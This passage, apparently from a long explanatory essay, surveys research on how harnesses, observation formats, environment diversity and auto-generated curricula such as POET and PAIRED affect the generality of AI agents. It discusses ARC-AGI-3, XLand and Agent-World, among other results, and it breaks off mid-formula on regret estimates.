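OpenAI's engineers looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, a technique called compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

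OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra found a large effect as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are some of the results at different settings for how much the model reasons:

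| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserved reasoning doesn't easily explain the bottom row. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be very little reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added more than 60 points. Much of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history. The table doesn't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction.

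Notes are more useful to an agent that knows what to record. When Astra had only the notes, it used them well. It invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves.

The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every company's model gets the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%. The adapter seems more reasonable for comparing models with people, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

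The foundation worries that people who write harnesses can build their own solutions into them, and it had good evidence for this before launch. A harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0.0% on another. The worry applies less to the adapter, which keeps a record of any conversation and contains no strategy for these games.

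Giving an agent more software tools doesn't always help. On the hardest games in *DiG-bench*, Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better with a full set of programming tools than with a basic harness. But the basic harness already preserved the models' reasoning where it could, and the games were usually short enough for the whole history to fit in context. Agents in ARC-AGI-3 may have been held back by the lack of a usable memory, which the models in *DiG-bench* already had.

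### Whether trivial strategies can win

A game can't test exploration if an agent can beat it with a trivial trick. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games can be beaten this way. Liew reports that ten take a single blind action, five take one action chosen after a little probing, and eight take the same action repeated 50 to 200 times. The other two take repeated presses or varied exploration.

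To guard against lucky wins, the designers let an agent play at random for a million steps and required that it never complete a level beyond the tutorial. They accepted that random play might sometimes complete the tutorial, which is meant to be easy. In one public game, a random policy completes the opening level one time in 355.

One action can complete at most one level, and every game has at least six, so Liew's one-step wins can't be completed games. His scores suggest that he counted a level as a game. His agent "solved" four of the 25 games and scored 0.2116, which is exactly $4\times1.15^2/25$, so each solved game received the maximum for a single level, as if it had no other levels. Under the official weights, an agent that completed only the tutorials of four six-level games would average at most 0.8%.

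Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click with empty coordinates crashes the game software, which then wrongly reports a win. He discloses this and excludes such wins from his agent's results. However, the log shows an error from the click action just before his agent's most dependable win, and he hasn't confirmed what caused that win.

The designers' random play is weaker evidence against his repeated-action claim. With five keys, the chance that a random agent presses the same one 50 times in a row is about one in $10^{34}$, so a million random steps would almost certainly miss such a trick. The designers also mapped the states that a player can reach in each level, which is more likely to find it, but they stopped each map at a set limit. Still, Liew gives human totals of between 350 and 1,843 actions for those eight games, so it is hard to believe that up to 200 presses of one key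 complete all the levels.

Liew is right that the public games are a poor measure, and the foundation agrees. It never reports official scores on them, and it has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human games.

### The same world in another format

An agent can also fail because of the format of its observations. Creus Castanyer and colleagues showed Craftax to GPT-5.6 Sol in three formats, with the same harness and reasoning effort. The model earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with the game's original text output, which describes the surroundings in words and coordinates. It earned 3.7% with images and 11.4% with a grid of text symbols and a legend. The grid puts neighbouring things next to each other, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct a map or recognise objects in a picture. Each score is an average of only five episodes, but all three models tested did best with the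 grid.

With a basic harness, Sol's score levelled off at about 11% as it was given more reasoning. With a harness that organises the agent's plans, landmarks and recent actions and adds guidance for the current part of the game, its score kept rising, to 15.8%. But a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did better with the basic harness.

Format may also explain some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3. Battleday and colleagues wrote text versions of five of its public games, keeping the logic as close to the originals as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. The improvement can't all be credited to the format, because the logic of the text games was not identical, the public originals are easier than the official set, and the harness preserved the model's reasoning.

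The models' parameters stayed the same in all these tests. A better format or a longer memory let a trained model use abilities it already had. Models do acquire something new when they learn an unfamiliar game within one session, which ARC-AGI-3 measures, but they gained the ability to learn this way during earlier training. To find out which affordances help a learner acquire general abilities, researchers would have to train identical models in environments that differ in a single affordance, then test them all under the same conditions.

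### Training inside a sandbox

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment close to that one. They trained two models by reinforcement learning inside their sandbox, on questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, academic tests and similar material. None of it came from the tests they used afterwards. Each model had to find the documents in files, often among unrelated ones, rather than read them in its prompt, and had to write its answer to another file. The reward depended only on that answer. They also trained the same models on the same material as plain text, without a sandbox, for comparison.

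These are the scores of Qwen3-4B, the small model that had done worse with a sandbox than without one:

| Test | In the sandbox, before and after | Text only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 46.0 → 51.0 |
| Physics | 25.6 → 30.3 | 22.9 → 23.0 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 56.4 → 57.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 → 13.2 | 10.2 → 10.8 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 8.6 → 10.6 |
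| Following instructions | 29.0 → 38.7 | 33.7 → 33.7 |

Training raised the model's average score in the sandbox by 10 points. It also made the model much less aimless, cutting the number of turns per task from 24 to 7. Practice at finding facts in files evidently helped it use a computer for mathematics and chemistry, which went beyond the training tasks. But some of the gain only made up for its initial clumsiness in the sandbox. Its final mathematics score of 53.3 was 21 points above its starting score in the sandbox, but only 7 above its starting score without one.

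Outside the sandbox, the average gain was 1.5 points, most of it from mathematics. Training on plain text slightly lowered the average, so sandbox training worked better for this model. The sandbox-trained model also checked its own work more often in its written answers, using about 37 such phrases per answer instead of 20. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it learned this habit from feedback on its actions. For the larger model, Qwen3-Coder, the average score outside the sandbox rose by just over one point with either kind of training, but after sandbox training it followed instructions less well both inside and outside the sandbox.

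Another comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of an affordance. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in the sandbox again with the same questions, but put the documents in the prompt instead of in files. The model still had the command line and the file editor, but no longer needed them to find the answer. Its average score in the sandbox afterwards was 31.4, compared with 36.1 when it had to search the files during training. Training with the documents in the prompt gave better results in biomedicine and on a programming test, but on most tests the model benefited more from its tools if the training tasks had given it a reason to use them.

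## How many different environments it takes

One way to require generality is to train a learner in more environments than it can memorise, as with the lever rooms. However, real networks have no sharp memory limit, and people mean several things by "different environments".

### More tasks or more worlds

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats an environment as a set of executable rules for actions, their effects, observations and feedback. A task is a goal within an environment, with starting conditions and a check for success. Task scaling adds goals under the same rules, while environment scaling adds environments with different rules. In a lever room, a new task could be to have exactly three levers down, or to open the door in as few pulls as possible. A new environment might have levers that work only in pairs, or a light that goes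 out after a correct pull.

Let $\mu_0$ be one fixed world, $p(x\mid\mu)$ the distribution of tasks in a world $\mu$, and $p(\mu)$ a distribution of worlds. Task scaling maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\mu_0)}\big[J(\mu_0,x)\big]$$

and environment scaling maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p(\mu)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\mu)}\big[J(\mu,x)\big].$$

$J(\mu,x)$ is the agent's return on task $x$ in world $\mu$ after it has had a fixed number of steps to adapt. Training therefore also improves how the agent learns during those steps. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent can do very well on the first objective and badly on the second, because nothing in $\mu_0$ penalises it for assuming that the rules never change. They accept that more tasks in one world may be enough for an agent that will only work there.

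The distinction between one environment and many is less firm than it looks in the formulas. Any collection of worlds can be described as a single world that picks a set of rules at random at the start of each episode and hides the choice from the agent. The agent's experience is the same either way. The useful question for a designer is which features stay fixed across episodes, because a learner can safely build those into its policy but has to discover everything else anew each time.

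### A threshold in regression

The cleanest measurement of how much variety a network needs comes from linear regression, a problem with no actions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on this problem. Each task was a hidden list $w$ of eight numbers. The network saw a series of examples, each with eight inputs $x_i$ and an output $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The researchers fixed a set of $M$ hidden lists, trained the network only on those, and tested it on new ones.

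Two known formulas serve as reference points. One is the best possible method for somebody who knows that $w$ is on the list of $M$ training tasks. It averages the tasks on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w_m\cdot x_i)^2}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w_m\cdot x_i)^2}}$$

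Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other formula, ridge regression, is the best method if $w$ could be anything drawn from a bell curve. With the examples stacked into a matrix $X$ and a column $y$, it is

$$\hat w_{\text{rule}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

With few training tasks, the network behaved like the first formula and failed on new tasks. It switched to behaving like ridge regression somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), and then solved new tasks about as well as any method can.

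Sixteen thousand tasks are far too few to cover an eight-dimensional space densely, since a grid with that many points would have fewer than four along each dimension. So the network did not succeed on new tasks by finding close matches among old ones, which is how the ARC Prize Foundation suspects some models solve its puzzles.

The list formula still scores better on the training tasks at any finite $M$, because it uses true information about them, so a perfect optimiser with enough memory would have kept the list. The network learned the general method because training fell slightly short of the best score, so the limits of gradient descent helped generality here. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold further but reduced accuracy somewhat. In Ngo's terms, this environment has an easy path to the general solution, though it doesn't strictly require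 that solution.

A network that has learned ridge regression generalizes only to linear relations. It will fail if the output depends on the square of an input, and training it on a million more linear tasks wouldn't change that.

### Levels, worlds and changing rules

Experiments with game-playing agents gave similar results at about the same time or earlier. Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse and colleagues (2020) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates from a random seed, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels the agents had never seen. With small training sets, agents did much better on familiar levels than on new ones in almost every game, and some games needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap. Past a certain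 point, adding levels even improved scores on the training levels, perhaps because a policy that no longer relies on memorising handles all levels better.

Each Procgen agent trained on one game, so all that variety was within a single set of rules. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open Ended Learning Team, 2021) varied the games as well as the landscapes. Its simulator, XLand, generates three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, platforms and movable objects, and puts one or more players in them. A goal is a logical combination of simple relations, such as "be near the purple pyramid, or keep the black cube away from the yellow sphere". The last generation of agents had played about 700,000 distinct games in 4,000 landscapes.

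The agents earned some reward on all but a handful of the held-out generated tasks, and those few were impossible for people too. This is a low bar, since an agent can earn some reward by reaching the goal once, briefly. The agents also coped with hand-designed versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they hadn't trained on. When an agent hadn't learned how to solve a task, it often moved objects around until the goal happened to be met and then stopped. Some of the hardest hand-designed tasks required about half an hour of further training, but agents that started from scratch couldn't learn them at all.

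The original XLand varied the goals but kept the laws of the world fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) introduced a successor that varies the laws too. Each task has its own production rules, which state what happens when certain objects touch. For example, a black cube and a yellow sphere might vanish and leave a purple pyramid, and the player might not be told this rule. The combinations allow more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can use an attempt to find out what the objects do.

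AdA solved many hand-designed tasks it had never seen, and improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players. Larger pools of training tasks gave better results, even when the pool grew from 200 million tasks to 25 billion. But all the tests took place in XLand. AdA had learned to discover production rules, and it would have had no use for that skill in a world with money or hidden intentions.

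### Nearly two thousand sets of tools

Researchers now do the same with language models. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) describes 1,978 environments built almost without human labour. For each topic, one AI agent collects real data from the web into a database. Another writes software tools that read and change the data, along with tests for the tools. The system then generates tasks, for example by walking through a graph of which tools depend on one another's outputs. It keeps a task only if an agent gets a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts. The models learn first by imitating 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, then by reinforcement learning.

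To measure the effect of variety, the team trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. The average score on four parts of existing tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Scores improved most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, then kept rising more slowly.

The result looks stronger than it is because the rise starts from the untrained Qwen3-8B model, whose listed scores on the same four tests average 18.4%. The first part of the rise therefore compares training with no training, and practice in any tool environment would probably have produced some of it. One test, on questions that need a web search, also accounts for about half of the total gain, with its score rising from 7.0% to 47.0%. The increase in scores between 10 and 500 environments is better evidence that variety itself helped.

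Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, report better results from 85 environments than rival projects got from collections often five times as large. They put effort into checking each environment and into making requests sound like those of real users, who leave things out. Their comparison changes the environments, tasks and training examples together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that the number of environments alone is a poor measure. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also names the shrinking benefit of just adding more kinds of environment as a main obstacle.

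### When more environments make a model worse

Adding environments can even make performance worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 image-based environments for *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, including mazes, card games, sliding-block puzzles and questions about graphs. They set 30 aside for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads both images and text, on growing subsets of the rest.

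At first they held the total amount of training fixed, so more environments meant less practice in each. To avoid this, they repeated the experiment with 256 training examples per environment. Success on the held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. On 20 environments included in every training set, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the model trained on 160 environments had the same practice as the model trained on 60, plus practice in 100 more, and performed worse. However, they seem to have added the environments in only one order, and a different 100 might have done less harm.

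Their explanation is that environments pull the network's parameters in opposite directions. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the losses in two environments. If training takes a small step to improve environment $j$, the loss in environment $i$ changes to approximately

$$L_i(\theta-\eta g_j)\approx L_i(\theta)-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j.$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_i\cdot g_j$ is positive and practice in one environment helps in the other; when it is negative, practice in one hurts in the other. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, a step along their sum reduces each loss half as fast as a step along that environment's own gradient. At −1, the gradients cancel and neither loss falls.

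To find the source of the conflict, Zhu and colleagues made a text version and a picture version of the same six puzzles. In the text version, six models that each trained on one puzzle averaged 70.4%, and a single model trained on all six scored 69.5%. In the picture version, the scores were 48.4% and 43.2%, and the gradients were strongly opposed more often. The puzzles were logically identical in both versions, so incompatible rules can't explain the difference. Too few training examples per puzzle might explain part of it. If these runs used the usual fixed total of examples, the single model got a sixth as many for each puzzle as a model trained on that puzzle alone, and learning to read pictures may take more examples than learning to read text.

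Their remedy is to choose environments for the abilities they exercise. They recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by the small model and half by a stronger one, and had GPT-5 divide the attempts into steps such as "identify the target position". After merging duplicates they had a list of 72 core abilities. The selection starts from an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the highest value of

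$$\text{Gain}(e\mid S)=\text{New}(e,S)-\max_{e'\in S}\text{sim}(e,e')-\max_{e'\in S}\max\big(0,-\cos(g_e,g_{e'})\big).$$

$\text{New}$ counts the abilities that the set doesn't yet cover, giving core abilities the most weight. The middle term penalises similarity to an environment already chosen, and the last term penalises conflicting gradients. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities.

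They also addressed the model's two main weaknesses, misreading pictures and misunderstanding the rules, with hints that training gradually removes. At first the model gets a full written description of the picture, a list of the key facts, a pointer to what matters in the image, and the rules. Within each stage the puzzles grow from small to large. Once the model can solve the large ones, the next stage removes one kind of hint and starts again with small puzzles. The model still does some practice at earlier stages so that it doesn't forget them. The hints matter most at the start, when the model would otherwise fail most of its attempts.

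These are the results on the 30 held-out environments, some of which take a single answer and some a series of moves:

| Training environments | Number | Single answer | Series of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All available, 256 examples each | 170 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| Random, balanced by category | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Selected, without the conflict penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
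| Selected | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Selected, with removable hints | 30 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Thirty selected environments did at least as well as all 170, which took nearly six times as much training. Dropping the conflict penalty removed most of the advantage over a random set, which supports the conflicting-gradients explanation. But the differences are only a few points, and the peak of 36.4% is hard to reconcile with this table. If that figure is on the same scale, 60 unselected environments did far better on the held-out set than the 30 the method chose, and the case for the method would be much weaker.

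The same 30 environments, selected using one model's gradients, also worked better than a random 30 for a larger Qwen model and for InternVL3-8B, which is from a different family.

*Agent-World* and this study seem to disagree about whether to keep adding environments. Part of the reason may be that the tool environments all share a format, in which the model reads text, calls a function and gets structured text back. The six puzzles interfered little with one another in text form. A shared format might let the model use the same parameters for many environments, whereas pictures of a card table and of a maze may need different ones. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many other ways, but training on the text and picture versions of all 200 environments would test it.

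### Rules that never appeared together

Neither team can say exactly how its test environments differed from its training ones. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) gave up realism to control that difference. Their worlds are Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid, where each row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6 once. Each world adds two to four rules from a stock of 49. A rule might say that no number repeats within a box, that a diagonal holds only odd numbers, or that row 6 equals row 1 with 3 added to every number, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

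A small network with about a million parameters trained on 500 worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each. One version got the extra rules as a short code, another got two solved puzzles from the same world, and a third had to manage without either. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each version solved completely:

| New at test time | No information | Rules in code | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
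| The puzzle only | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had all occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with two parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The network had almost no difficulty with a new combination of rules if it had been trained on those rules together before. For the third row of the table, Gangloff and Hůla split the rules into two groups, with the rules that link rows or columns by adding a number in one group, and no training world contained rules from both. Although the network had been trained on every rule, when the rules were given in code it did barely better on mixed worlds than the network that was given no information about the rules.

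Such a network can get full marks in training with two separate methods, one for each group. In a mixed world it has to use both at once, because it may need a number worked out from a box to fill in a linked row, which may then settle another box. Training never rewarded it for passing results between the two methods, so nothing made it learn how. Simon Schug and colleagues had earlier identified the relevant condition, which is that a chain of training worlds should connect any two rules, with neighbouring rules in the chain appearing together somewhere. The split fails this condition because no chain connects a rule in one group to a rule in the other.

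It took surprisingly few mixed worlds to fix this. Gangloff and Hůla kept the total at 500 worlds and mixed the groups in some of them. With 25 mixed worlds, accuracy with the rules in code rose from 67.6% to 89.2%, even though those worlds contained only a third of the cross-group pairings in the test. With 100, it reached 96.6%. Since the total didn't change, the improvement came entirely from which rules occurred together.

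The hardest case was a new rule built from parts that had never occurred together. For instance, the network had seen rules that link two rows, but none that links two columns. In this case, the network did worse with the code than without it. A likely reason is that a network that always gets a correct code in training never practises working out the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to find them when it misreads a code. Blanking out the code in half of the training puzzles raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%, which fits this explanation. In a related test that also left out every rule linking columns, doubling the training worlds to 1,000 raised the score only from 36.4% to 43.1%, still below the network without a code.

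These results all come from one type of small network. A large language model might combine rules more easily because its training text contains so many combinations.

### What counts as a different environment

Counting environments assumes that we can tell two of them apart. Zhang and colleagues propose a test from the agent's point of view:

$$d(\mu,\mu')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\Big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,\mu),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,\mu')\Big)$$

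An agent follows a probing policy $\pi$ for $H$ steps in each world and records its observations, actions and rewards as $z_{1:H}$. $D$ measures the distance between the two worlds' probability distributions over these records, and the formula uses the policy that makes this distance largest. If the result is zero, the agent cannot tell the worlds apart in $H$ steps, however different their code is.

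This measure catches one kind of false variety but misses another. Repainting the walls of a maze changes what the agent observes, so the distance between the two mazes is above zero even though the same route still leads to the exit. A designer also needs to know whether the second world requires anything the agent didn't learn in the first.

Training on one environment and testing on another gives a more direct answer, and Zhu and colleagues' results on six puzzles show how misleading labels can be. In one puzzle, the model must rotate a grid of numbers, and in another it must read a grid in a spiral. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the model trained on rotation scored 45.8% on the spiral puzzle, slightly more than the 43.5% of the model trained on the spiral puzzle. The spiral-trained model also scored higher on rotation, with 47.3% against 45.0%, so the two puzzles were practically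 one environment for this learner. Both models did slightly worse at noughts and crosses than before training. Choosing 30 environments to be as different as possible in their written descriptions was hardly better than choosing them at random.

Robotics experiments suggest that varying one feature of the training environments mainly helps a system handle new versions of that feature. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained robot arms to do tasks such as pouring water by imitating people. Demonstrations with more objects made the arms better with new objects, and demonstrations in more places made them better in new places. Adding demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. With both kinds of variety, the arms succeeded at two tasks about 90% of the time with new objects in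 new places. The experiments mostly tested object variety on new objects and place variety in new places, so they don't rule out that practice with many bottles also helps in a new kitchen, but designers can't count on it. Varying the objects and places also wouldn't teach the arms a new task, such as folding a towel.

### Whether any training set is wide enough

If general intelligence means doing well in every computable environment, as Legg and Hutter define it, no finite collection comes close to covering the range. But the experiments above didn't need to cover all their possible environments. A stock of 49 rules allows 231,476 combinations of two, three or four. Many have no solution, but 500 training worlds, probably a small share of the rest, were enough for 98.5% accuracy on new combinations. The network mainly needed to see rules in pairs, and there are only 1,176 pairs.

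Suppose this held much more widely, and a thousand basic skills made up everything we want an agent to do. Those skills form 499,500 pairs. An environment that requires ten skills at once covers 45 pairs, so about 11,100 environments could cover them all if no pair occurred twice. That number is within reach of the methods behind *Agent-World*. With a hundred thousand skills, the same calculation gives about 111 million environments.

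The calculation requires a list of skills. Gangloff and Hůla wrote their 49 rules themselves, and the 72 abilities in the picture environments are GPT-5's labels for what two models did there. An ability that no environment in the pool requires can't appear on such a list. Covering the list also did little to improve the model outside the kind of puzzle it trained on. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the selected environments and removable hints together raised the 4B model's score from 66.0% to 67.2%.

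AdA avoided the need for a complete list by learning to find out the rules of each new world for itself. With this approach, the training worlds only have to be varied enough to teach good ways of finding out rules. But those methods can be narrow too. Pushing objects together to see what happens works very well in XLand but is useless for learning a language. The regression network is the best case. It needed some tens of thousands of tasks to master an infinite range, because a single short formula solves every task in that range. Nobody knows whether a similarly compact method would work for all the tasks that people can learn.

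## Environments that grow harder with the learner

A learner gets the most from tasks it solves about half the time, but practice soon makes those tasks easy. Any fixed collection of mazes, however large, will eventually contain only mazes the learner has mastered and mazes it can't solve at all. An algorithm can keep up the supply of suitable tasks by inventing new environments as the learner improves. Putting several learners in the same world can also do this, because each has to cope with whatever the others have just learned.

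### Clune's proposal

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed leaving most of the design of an AI system to automatic search. Most researchers, he wrote, look for the components of intelligence one at a time, on the assumption that somebody will later combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. An AI-generating algorithm would learn the components instead. It would have three pillars:

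1. a search for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect;
2. a search for the learning algorithm that the network uses, known as meta-learning;
3. the automatic generation of environments to learn in.

Clune gave two main reasons for thinking this could work. First, in fields such as computer vision, learned features overtook the ones researchers had spent decades designing by hand. Second, evolution produced the human mind without having any intelligence of its own. He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

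Clune considered the third pillar the hardest because it isn't clear what to reward the environment generator for. A designer could reward it when learners trained in its environments do well on an intelligence test. But in an example Clune borrowed from Stanley and Lehman, breeding bacteria for their IQ scores would fail because every bacterium would score the same, leaving no basis for selection. Even once scores began to differ, they could mislead the search, as closeness to the exit did in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Clune therefore preferred to set no target and to keep generating new challenges along with solutions to them. He expected general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some of those challenges.

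### POET and its obstacle courses

The main demonstration of this idea is POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to train two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation. A walker scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A score of 230 and a finished course count as success. The algorithm works like this:

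1. Start with one course of flat ground and one agent with random parameters.
2. Train each agent on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's parameters and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well.
3. When an agent scores at least 200, copy its course and change the copy a little, for example by widening the gaps, raising the stumps or roughening the ground.
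4. Keep the new course only if the agent that starts on it scores between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Give priority to courses unlike the existing ones.
5. From time to time, try the other agents on each course. If one of them does better than the resident agent, a copy of it takes over.
6. When there are too many courses (20 in the main experiments), drop the oldest.

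POET solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. On three of them, the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. This behavior is a clear example of the local minima in Ngo's hard-paths hypothesis.

Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary curriculum, which started an agent on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step, towards a target course taken from POET. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder groups. However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. POET could not fail on the targets, because they were courses it had invented and solved. The curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used along the line of courses leading to the target, although POET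 had been training on up to 20 courses at once.

The test of transfer between courses is fairer. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without step 5, and it solved none of the courses in the hardest category, which combine high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. With step 5, it solved such courses in all three runs. POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace an agent in each of these runs, and about half succeeded.

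One of these transfers shows why training only on the target task can fail. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then tried the standing walker on the original flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent and, with further training, raised the score from 309 to 349. The crouching agent never stood up when it was left on flat ground for 3,000 rounds of training. A designer who wanted a better walker for flat ground would probably not have thought of adding stumps.

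POET produced a collection of specialists rather than a general walker, because each agent trains for its own course and nothing rewards a single network for handling all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest compound environments that score an agent on several courses together, but left this for later work. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about how to reach difficult skills, and little about how to make them general.

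### PAIRED and regret

POET needs a scoring range, such as 50 to 300, that somebody has chosen for the problem. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a reward that would make a level-building network find the right difficulty by itself. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. A builder lays out a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one block at a time. Two solvers, called the protagonist and the antagonist, then try the maze. The builder's reward is the regret, the difference between the two solvers' returns:

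$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ is the maze, $\pi^P$ and $\pi^A$ are the protagonist's and antagonist's policies, and $U^{\theta}$ is the discounted return in that maze. Training rewards the antagonist for increasing the regret and the protagonist for reducing it.

A simpler design would have just one solver and reward the builder whenever it fails. Suppose reaching the goal after $k$ steps is worth $0.99^k$. Some invented levels show how the two designs differ:

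| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Builder's reward: regret | Builder's reward: protagonist's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10 steps away, both reach it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Goal 20 steps away, only the antagonist reaches it | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Goal 100 steps away, only the antagonist reaches it | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Goal walled in, nobody can reach it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

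A builder rewarded when the solver fails can earn the most by walling in the goal, since no solver can then reach it. With regret as the reward, an unsolvable level earns the builder nothing because both solvers score zero. The table also shows that, among levels the protagonist fails, regret favours the easier ones, because the antagonist scores more for a short route than for a long one. The builder therefore earns most from the easiest maze the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to find a harder one once the protagonist learns it.

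Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy is

$$\pi^P\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta,\,\pi'}\big[U^{\theta}(\pi')-U^{\theta}(\pi)\big]$$

At equilibrium, no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall than the learner's, but the paper acknowledges that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium. The antagonist is also only a stand-in for the best possible solver. If neither the learner nor the antagonist can solve a solvable maze, the regret is zero, so the builder gets no more reward for that maze than for one with the goal walled in.

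People designed the test mazes, and the agents had not trained on them. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a builder that was rewarded when they failed solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither. Random blocks rarely form long walls, so those agents had almost no practice at following one. Agents trained with PAIRED still failed most of the time, and every test used the same grid, goal and movements as the training levels.

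### When regret estimates go wrong

Later methods dropped the second solver and estimated regret from a single agent's own records. One popular estimate, called MaxMC, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

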